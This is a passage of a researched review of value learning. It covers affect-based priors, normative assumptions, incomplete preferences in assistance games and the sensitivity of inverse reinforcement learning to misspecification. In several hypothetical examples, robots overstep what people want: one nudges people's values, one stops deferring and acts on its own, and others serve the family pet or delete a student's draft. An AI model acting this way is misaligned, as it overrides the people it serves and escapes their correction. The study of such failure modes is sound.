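An animal with such rewards learns which situations lead to them, and forms concepts that group situations with similar prospects. Sotala defines human values as concepts of this kind that people come to value for their own sake. The brain would record how good or bad each concept is at least partly as affect, which would change with the circumstances. The idea of lying awake would feel bad to the coffee drinker even at breakfast.

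Feelings behave in some ways like a value function. The value of food should depend on the state of the body, and rats that normally dislike intense salt want it when they are short of salt, even before tasting it in that state. Value should also spread from an outcome to whatever leads to it. A person who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later grow anxious about any occasion when someone might suggest one. These findings fit the definition but would also fit many others. Sotala acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and it also relies on the conjecture that what people like matters more than what they merely crave.

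A robot built on this definition would first list a person's sources of reward, including food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the feelings attached to the person's concepts and use the map to rank outcomes. It would judge its own plans the same way, so it would not rewrite someone's brain to make them easier to please if doing so conflicted with their current values. This only partly protects against the robot that overrides people, because Sotala would also let the robot nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided the change fits their current values.

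If affect does encode value, it could supply the information that behaviour leaves out when the planner is known. The three explanations of the coffee drinker who is sometimes alert and sometimes drowsy differ in how much better it is to be alert. The difference in value is 0 if the person likes the taste, 2 if they like being alert, and 4 if they like being alert and dislike the taste. Measuring how much better their prospects feel when they are alert would therefore identify one explanation. Sotala does not make this argument. The argument requires feelings and rewards to share a scale, and it does not cover the case where the planner is unknown.

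Sotala's robot would have to discover each person's sources of reward. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose giving the robot an initial list of these sources. They imagine a domestic robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner, because nobody told it about the bond between people and their animals. A robot that began with better assumptions about what people value could learn from fewer examples and would make fewer such mistakes while learning.

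They divide human values informally into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part they use a list of seven emotional systems from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who located them mostly in old regions deep in the brain that humans share with other mammals:

| System | What it drives | How it feels |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | exploring, and searching for things such as food or shelter | good or bad |
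| RAGE | attacking a specific threat | usually bad, though victory can feel good |
| FEAR | freezing, then fleeing | bad |
| LUST | courtship and reproduction | bad when frustrated |
| CARE | tenderness towards offspring and loved ones | very good |
| PANIC/GRIEF | seeking company after separation | very bad |
| PLAY | light-hearted activity that builds bonds and skills | good |

Human wants look far more varied than this list, but Sarma and Hay suspect that much of the variety is superficial. Two friends may disagree about dinner because one wants Indian food and the other Italian, but if the first wants spice and the second wants noodles, Thai food will please both. In the same way, a robot might trace conflicting demands back to a few shared drives. A later version of the proposal, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018), adds a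 middle layer of drives that humans have elaborated, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts.

None of these papers gives a formula for the prior. The simplest prior would treat the seven systems as features and the person's reward as their weighted sum. It would bring the problem close to those researchers can already solve when they know the planner. It would also break the tie between a reward function and its opposite, which a preference for simplicity cannot do. If the prior probability that a parent wants their child to be safe is a thousand times the probability that they want the child to be in danger, the robot can keep those odds however long it watches.

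Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical of a related idea, deriving a prior on planners by treating human biases as the best possible behaviour in some ancestral environment. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes people want roughly what would increase their genetic fitness. The second objection mostly doesn't apply to Sotala, or to Sarma and Hay, who start from the feelings that natural selection produced and not from fitness. Parents who adopt a child act on CARE without passing on their genes, and a prior based on CARE would predict this correctly.

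A more immediate problem is that the list may be wrong. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017), written by supporters of the proposal, calls for a programme to replicate the most important findings before anyone builds on them, partly because scientists still dispute how much of emotion is innate.

### What counts as a mistake

People tend to offer more for a product after hearing a high number than after hearing a low one, even if the number has nothing to do with the product. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect. Almost everyone regards such anchoring as a bias. But no record of a person's offers could rule out that they enjoy matching their offers to numbers they have just heard and are glad to pay for the pleasure, a possibility that one of Armstrong's readers pointed out.

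In one of two posts called *Normative assumptions*, both from 2017, Armstrong tries to find out why people are so sure that anchoring is a bias. He keeps the behaviour the same and changes the setting:

| Version of the experiment | What changes the price people offer | Armstrong's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Calm room | a random number | a bias |
| Rude or flattering vendor | an insult or a compliment | somewhere in between |
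| Broadcast | an insult or a compliment, with the world watching | perfectly rational |

Armstrong did not run these experiments. He was willing to bet that people would pay more after a compliment than after an insult, and the argument depends on readers sharing his three judgements.

The versions differ in how much emotion they involve. A random number in a quiet classroom affects nothing people care about, whereas an insult hurts and a public insult also threatens their reputation. The normative assumption would be that a change in behaviour probably reflects something the person wants when strong emotion accompanies it, and is probably a mistake otherwise. This restricts the planner, so an observer who accepts the assumption can no longer treat anchoring as a taste for random numbers, or anger at a public insult as a slip.

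Armstrong adds a similar assumption about the stories people tell about themselves. People describe themselves as having a few broad emotions, such as shame or joy, that cover many situations, and they dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions. If the coffee drinker feels nothing in particular about the evening cup and calls it a habit, the observer may count it as a mistake. If the cup reminds them of evenings with a parent who has died, it belongs to a larger story and the observer should not treat it as one. The observer favors simplicity by preferring a few wide-ranging wants to many narrow ones, but only after people have said which kinds of want to look for.

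In practice, people would first choose the main emotions and stories they care about and train a machine to recognise them. The machine would then study what people say about their values and start asking its own questions. Armstrong concedes that the training labels are more human answers, but expects this order to work better than letting the machine invent its own categories.

The assumption can fail because strong emotion sometimes causes mistakes. A buyer who walks away from a good house because the seller was rude may regret it for years. Armstrong admits that the scheme is vague and that other people and cultures would tell different stories. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour, so people may share these priors only in part.

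### What a feeling is evidence of

Regret seems to be more direct evidence, since it is a feeling about whether things turned out as a person wanted. In the other *Normative assumptions* post, Armstrong describes someone who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say "I'm happy with my gift" if they get the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" if they get the phone.

Let $\alpha$ be how much more reward the person gets from the sword than from the phone. The remarks are also actions, and the person may have reasons for making them that have nothing to do with the gift. Let $u_s$ be the extra reward for saying "happy" and not "unhappy" after getting the sword, and $u_i$ the same after getting the phone. Armstrong considers only a fully rational planner, $p$, and its reverse, $-p$. The person's remarks then leave two possibilities:

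$$p:\ u_s \ge 0 \ge u_i \qquad\qquad -p:\ u_s \le 0 \le u_i$$

Neither says anything about $\alpha$. Without a further assumption, the remarks show only what the person likes to say.

The normative assumption is that expressions of regret are true, so $\alpha$ cannot be negative. The observer now knows that the person does not prefer the phone, but still cannot rule out the reversed planner, because the person may want the sword, wish to hide this, and lie very badly.

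Suppose next that the person can do something to make the sword more likely. If they try to get it and then say they wanted it, they are evidently rational about gifts. They could still be rational about gifts and hopeless at lying, but a planner that works one way for gifts and the opposite way for speech takes longer to describe. A simplicity prior therefore favours the person who wants the sword, tries to get it and says so. With one assumption about feelings added, simplicity is useful again, as Armstrong and Mindermann hoped it would be.

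The example is simple because its assumption has no exceptions. In real life, someone unwrapping a present from a beloved but formal relative will say they are happy with it, whatever they feel. A reader of the post imagined a person who regrets every choice, so that their regret would reveal nothing. Each exception makes the assumption longer, and an observer free to invent exceptions can again explain away anything the person says. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, or looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body. He also warns that regret must be balanced against other assumptions, or the machine will merely minimise regret.

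Because observation cannot confirm these assumptions, Armstrong treats them as part of the definition of what the person wants, not as ways of measuring it that could be accurate or inaccurate. He asks only whether people would accept the definition.

### How drives attach to what people learn

An observer who could look inside a person's head might need fewer assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix about a poker game. Alice's hand loses only if Bob holds two tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

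Her thought process would show whether she wants money or Bob. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. If she wants Bob, she estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls when it is below one half. But an observer can use this difference only if it knows which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. Brains are not labelled, so the observer would have to work out what each part represents, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem.

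Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that the brain has to solve a version of this problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out with no knowledge and comes to hold everything a person knows about the world. The "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely specified by genes and contains the innate drives. An article about the theory in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. Shame depends on innate circuits, but no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "a scientist I admire".

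Byrnes's solution is a set of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. In his simplest example, the brainstem can detect a large spider in plain view and trigger alarm without any learning. A predictor receives signals from many learned concepts and learns to predict the alarm, as connections that improve its predictions grow stronger and the others fade. Eventually, hearing that a spider is behind the sofa activates the predictor, and the person feels afraid without seeing the spider. Byrnes supposes that there are many such predictors, perhaps thousands, for reactions such as crying, goosebumps and laughter.

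Other people's feelings require a further step, which Byrnes rewrote in the May 2026 version. A predictor for stress learns only while a person is paying attention to their own body, so it learns to recognise the concept of stress from their own experience. When the person's attention switches for a fraction of a second to a friend who looks stressed, the same concept becomes active and triggers the predictor, whose output now carries information about the friend. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit then makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's distress unpleasant, and does the reverse for an enemy. This circuit would produce both compassion and spite.

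The article in Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", though some findings support its outline. In songbirds, some dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches a song the bird memorised from an older bird, so a reward signal can depend on something learned. The regions that Byrnes assigns to innate control contain a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the mouse brain. Neither finding tests his account of how people read one another's feelings.

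As a prior about people, Byrnes's theory would limit how innate drives can be linked to learned concepts. A person could value almost anything, from baggy jeans to a scientist's good opinion, but only if experience could have connected it to an innate signal. Sarma and Hay do not describe a mechanism that turns seven mammalian systems into a taste for storytelling. A researcher with detailed brain recordings might train predictors like the brain's own to find out what Alice's neurons represent. Byrnes does not propose this and has a different use in mind.

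### A prior about people or a template for machines

In *Reward Function Design*, a collection of his work, Byrnes asks which reward functions would produce machines that do not pursue their goals ruthlessly. He treats human social instincts as evidence that such reward functions exist. Researchers would study these instincts and use them as a template for the machine's own reward. Sotala and Armstrong instead want to use feelings as a prior to help a machine infer what somebody else wants.

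Suppose a child has wandered off in a railway station. A robot that uses CARE and PANIC/GRIEF as a prior infers that the frantic parent wants the child back, and helps because its objective, as in a CIRL game, is to maximise the parent's reward. A robot built on the template does not fit a CIRL game, because it has a drive of its own and receives reward when the parent looks relieved.

The two uses also call for different facts. A prior should describe people accurately, including their worse side, because a robot whose prior omits spite will misread a good deal of human behaviour. A template should leave spite out, and can depart from human nature wherever that makes the machine safer. A template doesn't remove the need for inference, since a machine that is rewarded when its friends are pleased still has to work out whether they are pleased and whether what pleases them is what they want.

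Sarma and Hay describe the role of mammalian emotions in two ways. They present them as "implicit priors" on the values a machine has to infer, but they also describe desirable AI behaviour as coming from "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". On the first reading, a prior based on PANIC/GRIEF helps a robot understand a lonely owner. On the second, the robot might itself have a drive against being left alone, which seems undesirable in a household robot.

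Using human drives as a prior still leaves open whether to consult innate rewards or learned values. Byrnes points out that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their innate reward function would rate the drug as good, but their learned values rate it as bad. A prior built on innate systems alone would therefore favour taking the drug, while Sotala's definition, which looks at the feelings attached to learned concepts, would favour avoiding it. Most people would side with Sotala here, but that is a normative assumption that the neuroscience does not supply.

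### Which proposals answer the theorem

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Relation to the impossibility theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala | the reward function | came before it |
| Sarma and Hay | the reward function | came before it |
| Sarma and colleagues (2018) | the reward function | came after it but does not discuss it |
| *Normative assumptions*, on regret | the link between expressions and rewards | answers it |
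| *Normative assumptions*, on emotions and stories | mainly the planner | answers it |
| *Neuroscience of human social instincts* | the link between drives and learned concepts | addresses a different problem |

Armstrong wrote his posts after setting out the theorem on his blog and shortly before his paper with Mindermann appeared, so they are the only proposals here designed to overcome the theorem. Sotala came close to the problem by objecting that a list of choices ignores what goes on inside a person, but did not consider that every reward function might fit the list. Sarma and Hay were concerned with how quickly a machine could learn. They assumed that it would eventually succeed, and that a better starting point would spare people some of the errors it made while learning.

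None of these works proves that affect makes a person's reward function even partially identifiable. Armstrong's example of the sword and the iPhone comes nearest, since he derives which explanations survive each assumption, but it has one choice of gift and begins with only two planners. In his *reward learning summary*, he claims only that normative assumptions let an observer start to converge on better planner-reward pairs, and he expects people's values to remain underdefined even then.

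There does not appear to be a newer proof either. Recent research on identifying rewards takes its extra assumptions from sources other than affect. Shehab and colleagues assume that wants change rarely or depend on a few features. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed and treats the person as still learning how to get what they want, which is an assumption about the planner.

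## The case that people have no single reward function to recover

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people do not always have a complete set of preferences for a machine to find. Its example is someone who lives in a democracy but risks severe poverty, and who could move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two lives, and perhaps no further fact about the person would settle the ranking.

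Nearly all the work described so far assumes that a person's wants form a reward function, even if behaviour cannot show which one it is. This assumption is part of a wider outlook that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preferentist". It holds that people roughly maximise a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is), that rational agents ought to do so, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They reject all three claims, but CIRL depends most directly on the first.

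### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. When neither is true, the person has a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two cups of coffee will take the one that comes with a biscuit, but someone who can't decide whether to emigrate will probably still be undecided after an offer of £100 towards the fare. A reward function cannot represent a preferential gap because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

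Two utility functions can represent a person who cannot rank two options, even after one improves slightly. Suppose that staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, while leaving scores 1 and 9, and that the person prefers an option only if it does better on both. The person then prefers neither option, and raising the 9 to 9.1 doesn't change that. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete preference in this way, as the rankings on which a family of complete preferences all agree. Those complete preferences might belong to several people, or to one person who is unsure of their future tastes.

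The evidence that real people have gaps in their preferences is mixed. Psychologists can ask people to choose between two flats that differ in rent and commute, or they can leave out one flat's commute and ask what it would have to be for the flats to be equally good. The two methods give systematically different answers, which *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) takes as a sign that people lack a clear preference between some options. However, in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods, and most came close to textbook utility maximisation once he allowed for indifference. This result tells us less about decisions such as emigration, but it suggests that gaps are uncommon in everyday shopping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and expect people to weigh quality against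 cost readily when they buy groceries.

Even a model that gives a person several utility functions may assume too much consistency. It allows the person to leave some pairs of options unranked, but still requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, found violations of this rule and unranked pairs in the same data.

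A robot may also mistake missing data for incomplete preferences. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) notes that voters' preferences can look incomplete because the data cover only part of them, whereas a family's preferences may really be incomplete because its members disagree.

### Why being unsure of the reward function is not enough

The robot in a CIRL game does not know which $\theta$ is true, but it is certain that one of them is. *The Specification Trap* disputes this, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If Berlin was right, the person has no true utility function for Bayesian updating to find.

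The objection affects what a robot does. Let $\theta$ be the weight that the would-be emigrant puts on freedom, so that staying is worth $\theta$ and leaving is worth $1-\theta$, and let every value from 0 to 1 be equally likely. A CIRL robot with no more chances to learn acts on the mean, ½, and so rates the two options equally. A bonus of 0.01 for leaving would then make it choose leaving. A probability distribution over complete rankings therefore can't replace an incomplete ranking.

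A designer could respond by adding incomplete preferences to the set of candidates. The robot could then be unsure whether the person's preferences leave some options unranked, although its payoff could no longer be a single number. *The Specification Trap* argues that this only postpones the difficulty, because the robot must eventually choose one action. To do so it has to weigh the values, pick arbitrarily or ask the person, and asking about every decision does not scale. That objection is fair for a robot that makes thousands of decisions a day, but few of them are like emigrating, and asking seems right for those that are.

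### An assistance game that allows for gaps

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out how gaps in a person's preferences affect an assistance game. In their version, the human sends the robot a record of past choices. The robot can then make a proposed change, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows the change or switches the robot off.

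If the human has a single utility function and acts rationally, deferring to the human is always optimal for a robot that is uncertain about that function. If the human makes random errors and the robot is certain about the function, deferring is never optimal, because the human would sometimes turn down a good proposal.

Trouble arises when a rational human has two utility functions and has to choose anyway, as people who compare chatbot answers for AI companies usually do. Suppose that someone must decide each evening whether to visit a parent in a care home or read to their child. Visiting is better by 1 for the parent and worse by 1 for the child. The person puts a weight $w$ on the parent and $1-w$ on the child, and $w$ varies a little from one evening to the next around an average of $t$. Benavoli and colleagues show that

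$$P(\text{visit}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,\lvert \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 \rvert}\right)$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the advantages of visiting on the two utility functions, here 1 and −1, $\tau$ measures how much $w$ varies, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $t$ is 0.55 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the person visits on 69% of evenings.

A robot that assumes a single utility function concludes that the person slightly prefers visiting and chooses wrongly three evenings in ten, although the person has made no mistakes. Once the robot is certain of that conclusion, it expects to gain 0.1 by driving to the care home and only 0.069 by asking first, so it stops asking.

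The remedy is to let the person answer that neither option is better, and to give the robot a separate payoff for each utility function. One action then beats another only by dominating it, and no alternative dominates deferring to a rational person. This guarantee is weaker than the original one, because driving to the care home unasked is better for the parent and so is not dominated either. Benavoli and colleagues add the sensible rule that the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable.

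### Preferences as products of reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see gaps in people's preferences as one result of how people construct preferences from reasons. A preference for one film over another leaves out the reasons for it, such as one film being funnier or more beautiful. In their model, a person first judges the options by each relevant concept, such as honesty or health, then weighs these judgements against one another as far as the context allows, and finally acts on the result. Gaps appear when the person cannot weigh the judgements against one another.

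They also point out that a reward attached to each state and action cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, unless the state records what the person promised. A utility function over whole histories can express that wish, but it is harder to identify. One that gives 1 to exactly what the person did always fits the person's behavior, as the greedy reward function does.

Preferences also change. When they change because people learn more, a robot can aim for what those people would want if they were better informed. That does not help with someone who takes up an art to come to appreciate it, because neither their old tastes nor their new ones are mistaken. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some preferences while interacting with a machine, so a system that satisfies them may have shaped them first. Current theory does not yet account for this. Ananthakrishnan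 and colleagues let $\theta$ change between rounds, but they fix the whole sequence before the game begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, rather than preferences, as the target. Such an assistant would help the would-be emigrant think the decision through without pretending to know the answer, and would refuse to harm other people. They acknowledge that the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences.

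### Inferring one value from another

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the complaint that utility functions leave out reasons, which is that a machine could infer people's instrumental values from their more basic ones. Almost everyone would object to a scorpion in their bedroom, including people who have never encountered one and so have never shown this in their behaviour. Others can predict the objection because a scorpion threatens things people are already known to care about, such as their health.

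In the proposed formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus its expected impact on other outcomes that the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \big[V(x_i) - V(\neg x_i)\big]\,\big[P(x_i \mid o) - P(x_i \mid \neg o)\big]$$

This is a simplified form. The probabilities are the person's own beliefs, and $\neg$ means "not". De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, and that the vaccine has an intrinsic value of −2 because it makes her arm sore. The vaccine is then worth −2 + 20 = 18 to her. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth −2. A robot that concluded only that Miriam finds vaccines rewarding would keep offering them to her after she became immune.

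The formula is a structural prior because it restricts which values a person can hold together. For example, under the formula, Miriam cannot dread flu and trust the vaccine yet place no value on getting vaccinated. This restriction makes the formula useful for predicting what people would want in situations nobody has faced before, including catastrophes.

It does much less to identify the basic values, because different combinations of values and beliefs can still produce the same behaviour. Miriam would make the same choice if flu were worth only −50 to her and she thought the vaccine cut her risk by 40 percentage points. The formula also allows for a Miriam who wants flu and has the vaccine because she always picks the option she values less. De Font-Reaulx excludes this case by assuming that people act to get what they want.

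None of this requires affect. The formula takes the intrinsic values as given, and de Font-Reaulx calls it empirically implausible that they are simply pleasure and pain. A robot could start from what Miriam says she cares about. Feelings might still help to supply $r(o)$ when someone can give no further reason for valuing something, as Hume remarked of a person who hates pain, although people do not always like what they want.

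The formula doesn't conflict with gaps either, even though de Font-Reaulx gives each outcome a single number. A robot could apply the formula to each utility function separately and would then predict that emigrating increases security and reduces freedom, without ranking the two.

### What remains of the identifiability problem

If people have preferential gaps, a robot that never arrives at a complete ranking may have learned all there is to learn. But Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also applies if we replace the reward function with two utility functions, a partial ranking or a list of evaluative concepts, since a planner can still produce the same behavior whatever input it is given.

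Benavoli and colleagues avoid this result by assuming a rule for how people choose. They dismiss an earlier model of an irrational human who minimises utility as unrealistic. That is reasonable, but it is the kind of normative assumption the theorem shows to be necessary. Even with their assumed rule, the robot recovers only how each utility function ranks the options, not how much better one option is than another.

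Allowing more utility functions per person makes the problem worse, because more behaviour then fits. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies explanations that use several rankings, where each choice need only be the best under one of them. With coffee, tea and juice, three rankings that each put a different drink first can explain any choice from any menu. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* considers people who combine several utility functions in a way that depends on the menu. It finds that, under an additional assumption, five utility functions for each "mistake" are generally enough to explain their choices. An observer therefore has to limit the candidate explanations beforehand. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) reaches the same conclusion, even though it does not require preferences to be transitive.

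Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a prior of their own, resource rationality, which explains apparent mistakes as a good use of limited time and thought. The coffee drinker's evening cup, for example, may be a habit that saves the effort of deciding. They say that this prior may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It excludes the reversed planner, since nobody economises on thought to get what they least want, but not the greedy pair, in which people want exactly what they do and so make no mistakes that need explaining. Their three-stage model also makes choices harder to interpret, because one choice could reflect what the person values, how they weigh it or how they decide. They concede that decisions alone may not reveal people's evaluative concepts, and suggest taking these partly from language models, which have learned them from human writing.

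Economists have had a similar dispute about whether true preferences lie beneath people's mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists for trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly, arguing that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside each person. A planner-reward pair is open to the same criticism if one takes the reward function to be something in the head. *The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that reconstruction needs no inner agent, only a standard for how a person's attitudes should fit together. On that view, the standard partly determines what the person's preferences are. Armstrong similarly treats normative assumptions as part of the definition of what someone wants.

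A robot that accepts gaps in a person's preferences must also distinguish them from its own ignorance, because it should leave the gaps to the person but can reduce its ignorance by watching or asking. The parent who visits the care home on 69% of evenings could have two utility functions with a varying weight, or one utility function and a habit of making mistakes. Data on other choices could help the robot tell which, because varying weights produce inconsistency only where the two utility functions conflict. But this works only if the robot already knows what the mistakes look like. Low regret also becomes a less clear goal, because regret is measured separately for each utility function. Even a robot that knew both functions perfectly could not bring both regrets to zero on any one evening.

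## How much error in the model of the person can be tolerated

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) warn against assuming the wrong bias. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student is noisily rational cannot tell whether they underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a robot acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

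No realistic planner will be exactly right, so the practical importance of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on how much small errors in the planner distort the inferred reward function. Researchers who accept the theorem disagree about this. If the distortion is small, designers can start from a reasonable psychological model and improve it as they go. If it is large, misspecification (a mismatch between the assumed model of the person and their actual behavior) may be insurmountable in practice, as Skalse warns.

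### Which errors the standard models survive

Let $f$ be the planner that the observer assumes and $g$ the one that the person actually has. The person's true reward function $R^*$ produces the policy $g(R^*)$. An observer with unlimited data settles on some reward function $R_h$ that would produce the same policy under the assumed planner, so that

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call $f$ robust to $g$ if every $R_h$ that the observer could reach in this way is equivalent to $R^*$. They also require that $f$ give equivalent answers when it is correct, and that the person never do anything that $f$ rules out. They count two reward functions as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

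| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum-entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann rule can be wrong about how often people slip, as long as the person's most frequent action in every state is a best one. Someone who chooses drinks carefully in the morning and carelessly at night does not follow the rule with any single $\beta$, but an observer who assumes the rule will still find the best policy. The condition fails for the coffee drinker who has coffee every evening out of habit but would be better off with tea, and for someone who usually picks what they like least.

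A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows for people who are slightly mistaken about a task's objective, provided that a nearby reward function would fully explain their behavior. This condition is unavoidable for the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy planners, because an error has limited consequences only if the person behaves exactly as the assumed planner would with a slightly different reward function.

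### How a small error can produce a large one

In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function, and left the matter to later work. A year later they proved that it need not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance $d$ between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they have almost nothing to do with each other. The main condition for $f$ to be $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ is then

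$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

Their Theorem 4 concerns planners whose behaviour does not change under potential shaping, including all three in the table. In any environment where actions make a difference, such a planner is not $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's.

Skalse and Abate explain the result with three states, which might be leaving work, being at a bar and being at home. Suppose a person leaving work can go straight home or stop at the bar first. Stopping at the bar is worth 0.9 to them, and going home is worth 0 from either place. Their discount factor is 0.9 and their $\beta$ is 1, so they stop at the bar on 71% of evenings.

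An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 looks for rewards $a$ for the bar and $b$ for the journey home that satisfy $a + 0.89b = 0.9$. The true rewards satisfy this equation, but so do $a = 89.9$ and $b = -100$, which describe someone who loves the bar and hates the journey home. At the person's real discount factor of 0.9, these rewards would make the bar worth 89.9 − 90 = −0.1, so a robot that used them would steer the person straight home. Potential shaping moves reward from one moment to another and adjusts the amount to allow for discounting. If the discount factor is slightly wrong, the adjustment is too, and the error grows without limit as more reward is moved. The right discount factor is also hard to look up, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

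A similar theorem applies when the observer is wrong about what actions do. On a slippery floor, someone who steps to the right might land on the square to their right or on either of the squares diagonally next to it, with equal probability. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for any rightward movement, and a second gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. For both, the rewards for leftward movements are the same numbers with opposite signs. A step to the right is worth 1 on average to each of them, so they behave identically on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, the first person would step right and the second would step left.

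Skalse and Abate also prove that, for every planner whose output changes smoothly with the rewards, a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward function. At $\beta = 1$, a person who values coffee 0.01 more than tea chooses it 50.25% of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less chooses it 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point in the recorded frequency is therefore enough to make one person look like the other.

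This reversal does little harm, because a person who is nearly indifferent between the drinks loses very little if the robot serves the wrong one. The distance measure limits regret only as a share of the most that the person could lose, so when that maximum is tiny, even a large share of it is a small loss. Requiring rewards to have a certain overall size does not prevent the reversal, since most of that size can lie in parts of the reward function that the person's choices do not affect.

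The theorem about discounting is more serious, but how serious depends on how the robot plans with the rewards it infers. A robot that both inferred the rewards and planned at 0.89 would correctly send the person to the bar, because the two errors cancel. They stop cancelling when the situation changes, and acting in new situations is the main reason for inferring a reward function. For example, if the bar had rooms, the robot might book one every night to spare the person a journey they do not mind.

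The false explanation also requires implausible rewards, with extreme pleasure at the bar and extreme pain an hour later. A structural prior that excluded such swings would rule it out. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions for this reason, but caution that the restriction must not exclude the true one. They also note that their guarantee covers the worst case, so a single contrived pair of reward functions can defeat it.

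Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied this question in 2022, using the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Many of the 2022 results also rely on a technical condition called strong log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds.

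### Wrong assumptions about options and information

Some of the most damaging errors concern the person's circumstances rather than their psychology. If someone drinks tea for a week because the coffee machine at work is broken, an observer who doesn't know this will take the tea as evidence that their taste has changed. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that misjudging which options a person had can be catastrophic.

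Mistakes about what a person knows have similar effects. If someone walks across town to a café, finds it closed and walks home, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will wrongly conclude that they wanted the walk.

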